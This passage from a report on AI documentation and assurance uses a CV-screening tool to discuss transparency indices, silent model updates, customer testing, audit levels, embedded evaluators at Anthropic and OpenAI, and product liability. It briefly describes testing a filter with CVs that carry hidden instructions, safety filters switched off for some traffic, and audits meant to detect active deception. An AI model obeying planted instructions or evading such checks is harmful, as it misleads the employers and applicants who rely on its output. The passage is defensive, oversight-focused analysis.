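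Some of the blanks probably come from the tool, which found no intended use for any of the 97,940 models. That is hard to believe, because about 60% of the cards in Mamirov and colleagues' sample of 100 from Hugging Face mentioned uses the model was not for, so many developers evidently do write about use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what a buyer gets from an automatically generated record than of what developers have written.

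The screening firm could produce a valid record for its own tool in a few minutes. If the record lists the rented model's version as "latest", it will pass validation, but a year later nobody will be able to tell from it which model ranked the applicants.

### What agent developers disclose about safety

A model card covers only part of what makes an agent safe. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The agents included chat assistants with tools, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The index's website still showed this edition as the latest in June 2026.

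The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 agents and has 45 fields for each, including eight about safety. No information was found for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with about 8% of the other 1,110 fields. Developers had published no results of internal safety tests for 25 agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine developers reported their agents' results on capability tests.

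The business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. This group matters most to an employer because several of these products automate HR work. Their developers tend to offer data security certificates instead of tests of what the agent does. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that a security firm had tested its Breeze agents for weaknesses, but gave no method or results. A data security certificate, like one for a management system, doesn't show how often an agent sends a rejection to the wrong person.

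An empty field means the team found no public information, and a developer may have run tests that it keeps private or shows to customers on request. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They didn't test any agents themselves, so the Index doesn't show which ones are safe or whether what the developers published is true.

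### How documents go out of date

A model card that is accurate at release can be out of date a month later. The most troublesome cause is a silent update, in which the provider changes the model behind a name that customers already use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A provider can avoid this by offering versions that stay fixed until it retires them.

Suppose the screening firm uses a name that always points to the newest version, and repeats its main tests every 90 days. An update that arrives at a random moment will go unnoticed for 45 days on average. If the tool ranks 400 applicants a day, that is 18,000 people ranked by a model the firm never tested. The firm could instead run the same 50 CVs every night. If an update changes 5% of shortlisting decisions, the chance that at least one of the 50 changes is:

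1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The firm would first have to find out how much the results normally vary from night to night, since many models don't give exactly the same answer twice.

When the provider withdraws a fixed version, the firm has to move to a new one by a set date, and its old test results are for a product that is no longer sold. Even while a fixed version is available, the provider might put a stricter filter in front of the model or run it in a compressed form to save money. Either can change what customers get without changing the version number.

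Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely revise their documentation after major updates, but give no figure. The 2025 Transparency Index found that all 13 companies it covered published a change log. Seven of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also disclosed a protocol for naming and retiring versions. Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not. Without a disclosed protocol, customers don't know what to expect from the next change.

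In the 2024 edition, Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate, but in the 2025 edition it said it did not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its newer Nova models. Its cloud platform does label each model with a stage in its life cycle. Public commitments on incidents are also incomplete. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero in the area that includes reporting of security and misuse incidents.

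A company can earn a point on the Index by disclosing its rules, whatever they are, so even having the point doesn't show how much notice customers get. The AI Act requires providers to keep their documentation for builders up to date, but sets no notice period for changes. The firm therefore needs its contract to cover fixed versions, retirement dates and incident notices.

A notice is useful if the firm can tell from it whether to retest and what to retest. All the entries in this table are invented.

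| Item | Useful | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | On 1 December, version 4.3 replaces 4.2 for customers who haven't chosen a fixed version | "We've made our models even better" |
| Retirement | Version 4.2 stays available until 1 June | "We will phase out older versions in due course" |
| Known effects | Extracts dates from Polish CVs more accurately; gives shorter reasons | "Improved quality across all tasks" |
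| Published results that no longer apply | The test of hidden instructions used the old filter; new results on 10 December | A new card at the same address, with no list of changes |
| What to test again | Anything that depends on the length or format of answers | "Please test your application" |
| Incident | From 3 to 5 December, the model ignored everything after page 50 of long files | "Some users may have experienced degraded performance" |

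With the useful incident notice, the firm can search its logs for long files from those three days and rank the applicants again. The vague notice could mean anything from slow answers to hundreds of wrong rankings.

### Why documentation stays poor

Cost is usually the obvious excuse for thin documentation, but testing a model costs much more than writing about it. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee took about 40 minutes each to write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. An honest section on limitations takes more work, because somebody has to look for them first. The cost of testing may explain many thin cards from hobbyists and small teams, but it doesn't explain the ranking of the large companies, since Writer and AI21 Labs have far less money than Google or Meta and scored much higher.

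Secrecy is a better explanation for the large companies. According to the report on Anthropic, the information for 27 of the 100 indicators is proprietary. Google argues that competitors and attackers could combine details of its computing power with other facts to reconstruct its methods. This concern would explain the low scores on data and computing power. IBM's score of 95 only partly answers it, because IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million and so may have less to lose by explaining how it built it. But secrecy doesn't justify withholding error rates.

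Fear of lawsuits probably also discourages disclosure. Anthropic settled one copyright case over training data for $1.5 billion, and only IBM among the 13 companies disclosed its sources of licensed data. Wan and colleagues also suggest that disclosing risks could expose a company to claims from customers. The same fear can lead developers to write more disclaimers and terms of use. Among the 100 most downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' study, 89% of the sections on limitations included a disclaimer. All 13 companies in the Index published their terms of use, which can help them in court.

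The last explanation is that too few readers ask for better documentation. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points on the Index. Those that also sell to consumers averaged 30, and those that sell only to consumers averaged 22.5. Business customers take on some of the model's risks, so they have more reason to ask questions before they buy. Liang and colleagues also found that downloads rose moderately after they added their model cards, which suggests that some users pay attention. Amazon sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee a high score.

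Secrecy and legal risk seem to best explain what the largest developers withhold about training. Weak demand is a more convincing explanation for the lack of information that builders need most, such as error rates and known failures. A small firm can't do much about that, but large employers could refuse to buy screening tools whose developers can't supply this information. Those developers would then have a reason to press their model providers for it.

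## When a downstream user may rely on a developer's documentation

Customers often reason, "The provider tested it, so my product is safe in this respect." The screening firm reasons like this when it treats the model provider's test of hidden instructions as a test of its own tool. The retail chain does the same when it accepts the firm's accuracy figure for its own vacancies. The inference works only if five premises are true:

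1. The provider tested the version and settings that the customer uses.
2. The test inputs and users resembled the customer's.
3. The provider measured something that gets worse when the harm gets worse.
4. The provider reported the results honestly and completely.
5. The safeguards that were on during the test are still on.

If one of them is false, the product may still be safe, but the provider's test is no longer a good reason to think so.

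Small doubts about each premise add up. A customer who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 59% sure that all five hold (0.9^5). If the customer is 50% sure of one premise and 90% sure of the rest, that figure falls to 33%. A check that makes the customer 95% sure of the doubtful premise raises it to 62%, while becoming 95% sure of one of the others instead adds less than two points. A small firm should therefore start by checking the premise it trusts least.

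### Affordable checks

A customer can easily get the version or settings wrong without noticing. Brundage and colleagues call it "configuration drift" when the model stays the same but the system around it changes, for example when a company relaxes a filter or changes which users it sends to which model. They also warn that an audit may cover a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. Similarly, a provider might publish results for its flagship model while the screening firm rents a smaller, cheaper one. The firm can compare the version and settings in its own requests with those on the model card in about ten minutes. If they differ, it should repeat one published test with its own settings.

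In the best-known case of test inputs that didn't match a customer's, Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold American hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the tool scored 0.63, compared with between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's documents. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the tool. Even if so, the published scores were a poor guide to the results a hospital would get without that tuning.

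The retail chain could run a similar test on last year's applications. Two recruiters who each read 500 CVs at three minutes per CV would need 50 hours in total. If they agree that 100 applicants were suitable and the tool shortlists 60 of those, it probably shortlists between 50% and 69% of the chain's suitable applicants overall, which would be enough to reject a vendor's claim of 80%.

The Michigan study also shows how a measure can fail to capture harm to patients. An alert helps most when doctors haven't yet acted, but of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the tool flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. A tool that mostly flags patients whom doctors are already treating could score well even if it saves few lives.

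A customer can use a spreadsheet to check whether a published score is sensitive to the mistakes it worries about, by changing some correct answers into those mistakes and seeing how much the score changes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and five of those took a career break. If a screening tool started rejecting all five, its overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point. The customer would need a separate figure for applicants with career breaks.

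A report can mislead without containing a false figure. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic did regard its estimate as more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

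Selective reporting has a similar effect. If a provider runs ten tests of 100 CVs each on a model that is right 80% of the time, and publishes only the best result, the published figure will average about 86%. The customer can ask in writing, "Did any test of this behaviour give a worse result than the one you published?" A refusal is informative, and a false answer may later support a legal claim.

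Safeguards can disappear after a test or never apply to some users, as when Anthropic ran contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. To check that its filter still works, the screening firm could send its tool 20 harmless CVs with hidden instructions every week. If the filter normally misses 2% of them, three or more will get through in fewer than one week in a hundred. If the filter is off and half of the instructions work, at least three will almost certainly get through.

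### Documents, tests and outside parties

For the screening tool, the questions divide as follows:

| Question | Source of the answer | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model provider allow its model to be used in hiring? | Documents | Acceptable use policy |
| Which version ranks our applicants, and when does it retire? | Documents | Technical file, contract and change notices |
| Who checks CVs for hidden instructions? | Documents | Model card and instructions for use |
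| Does a career break lower an applicant's ranking? | Own tests | Pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap |
| How many suitable applicants does the tool miss for our jobs? | Own tests | Last year's applications |
| Do recruiters read the CVs below the cut-off? | Own tests | Logs of which CVs they opened |
| Did the provider leave out worse results? | Outside party | An auditor who can see unpublished tests |
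| Do the provider's safeguards cover all its traffic? | Outside party | Inspection of the provider's internal systems |
| Is the firm's technical file true? | Outside party | A tester who can see the prompt and rerun the tests |

A supplier's documents are a good source for what it permits or promises, but they can't show how the tool treats the chain's applicants unless somebody has tested it on applicants like them. The chain or the firm can usually find that out for itself. An outside party is most useful when the supplier holds the evidence and has a reason not to show it.

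How some questions can be answered depends on the circumstances. A model card can show how the tool handles Polish CVs if the provider tested it on them. The chain can test how the tool handles career breaks only if it has access to the tool, so it should ask for a trial account before it signs.

### How people use the documents

People who build on other companies' models already run into cases where these premises fail. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry*. The practitioners reported difficulties including missing information and gaps between claimed and actual performance. Interviews with 12 people from one platform can't show how common these problems are, but the team's measurements of the platform supported the practitioners' accounts.

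Some experimental evidence suggests that documentation changes what readers notice. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they worked on it. The eleven who also received a datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, though, and people who mention a problem in front of a researcher may not be willing to delay a product because of it.

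Readers without training in machine learning have a harder time with model documentation. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed 30 people ordinary model cards and interactive ones that let them try the model. The first participants were experts, and the later ones were analysts who use models in their work. The team concluded that careful design and interactivity matter for non-experts, because most documentation is written for specialists. For example, an HR manager is likely to learn more from running ten familiar CVs through a tool than from reading a table of error rates.

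None of these studies measured whether documentation led people to choose a better model or build a safer product. Liang and colleagues saw downloads rise after they added model cards, which is closer to measuring a real decision, but a download doesn't show that anyone read the section on limitations. The evidence supports giving people documents to prompt their own questions. It is much weaker support for the idea that a published warning will stop a customer from misusing a model.

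### Testing in the customer's setting

In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's media regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which tried this kind of testing on generative AI. The pilot paired 17 organisations that were using AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested whole applications in fields such as healthcare and finance, rather than the models inside them.

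Testers spent much of their effort deciding what to test, since general benchmarks rarely matched what could go wrong in a particular application. Suitable test data seldom existed, so they had to create both realistic and unusual cases. They also found it useful to examine the steps inside an application. For example, a tester who sees only the screening tool's final ranking might blame the model for a low score when the CV-reading step had dropped half the page.

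Testers often used another language model to grade the answers. This is inexpensive, but people need to check the grader. If a grading model approves 95% of the tool's comments, a recruiter could read 50 of the approved ones. If ten were plainly wrong, the 95% figure would be far too high.

Because the organisations volunteered and the pilot's report concentrates on how to test, the report is better evidence that customers can do this testing than of how often vendors' figures mislead them. It also suggests that testing takes more judgement than a vendor's phrase "independently tested" implies.

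### What an audit can add

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of audits for the companies that develop the most capable models. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices, using information that the public can't see. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility when proposed |
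|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal information about the system | Already possible |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Parts of the models' internal workings, training and test logs, unredacted safety cases, and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Not yet possible |
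| 4. Very high | Continuous | Systems, computing hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet possible |

A customer should ask which level an audit reached, because audits at the two lower levels may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. For example, an auditor who relies on the logs a company supplies could spot a calculation error in them, but might not learn that the company had held back other logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

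A level 2 audit would help with several of the premises, because the auditor makes checks that the screening firm could not do properly by itself. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and develops statistical signatures to confirm that the model under audit is the one customers get.

But the proposal doesn't cover companies that only integrate or deploy other companies' systems, such as the screening firm. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model. They also say high-risk settings still need their own assessments. Even a perfect audit of the model provider wouldn't examine the chain's applicants, the firm's prompt or the recruiters' habits.

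The chain may therefore get more from a smaller audit of the screening tool itself. If a tester charges €15,000 to examine the prompt under a confidentiality agreement and rerun the main tests, five employers could pay €3,000 each. The tester would also have one less reason to please the vendor if the employers were paying.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues recommended embedded assessors, who work inside a developer's offices with access close to an employee's. The developer would have to explain any refusal of access. It would also make a named senior employee responsible for its response and publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that didn't resolve them.

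The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced meet parts of this:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, under a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
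| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

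Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic lets evaluators such as METR see the evidence and publish their conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

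METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large assessment under such terms, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR reported that its evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not supply the unredacted report, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

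Readers of such a report have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement because METR has less to lose from an unfavourable finding and can disclose when a conclusion rests on evidence it had to leave out. But a reader who doubts METR's judgement can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's findings without redactions.

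Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Those limits are considerable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

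Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but finds that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. A six-week review with published limits provides useful evidence mainly about the tests it covered.

Money and personal ties can make evaluators less independent, even when they have full access. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, and that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models.

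Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees. The point about authority is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, so its reviews can at least make such disagreements public.

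Little of this helps the screening firm directly, because OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They could make the firm more confident that a provider reports honestly, but they don't cover how the model handles Polish CVs.

### Who bears the loss

If a customer relies on a document that turns out to be wrong, the contract usually determines how much the customer can recover. Software suppliers commonly sell their products "as is" and cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the screening firm pays the model provider €30,000 a year, and a fault in the model costs the firm €400,000 in refunds, legal fees and compensation. With a cap of one year's fees, the firm recovers at most €30,000. If the firm's contract with the retail chain has a similar cap, the chain also bears much of its own loss.

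A statement in a model card is therefore more useful to the firm once it is in the contract. The firm could ask the provider to warrant that it tested version 4.2 as the card describes, and to give 60 days' notice of changes. A large provider may refuse, but even a narrow warranty gives the firm a clearer claim than a web page that the provider can edit. Liability caps generally don't protect a supplier that lied deliberately, though this is hard to prove. Regulators' fines go to public funds, so they don't compensate the firm.

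Product liability law gives injured people a claim that doesn't depend on a contract. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and doesn't require claimants to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model provider could face a claim over a system that another company built.

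Under the directive, courts consider a product's instructions when they judge whether it is defective, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so, so a developer with sparse records could be unable to defend itself. A manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

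The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. It would help a heart attack patient whom a faulty triage service sends home. It does much less for a rejected applicant, because discrimination and purely financial loss don't by themselves create a claim. The retail chain can't use it to recover the cost of bad hires either, since only natural persons can claim. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

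Applicants therefore have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law, and they will usually bring claims against the employer first. An employer that uses a biased tool has still made the hiring decision, and a vendor's certificate doesn't by itself excuse the employer. The vendor may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about screening software, a federal judge ruled in July 2024 that claims could proceed against the vendor as an agent of the employers that used its software. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

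From December 2027 the AI Act will add duties that an employer can't pass to its supplier. The retail chain will have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and make sure that any data it controls are relevant. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the chain has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the firm and the authority. A chain that has kept a record of its own test on last year's applications, with the date and the result, will find it much easier to show that it took these duties seriously than one that kept only the vendor's brochure.
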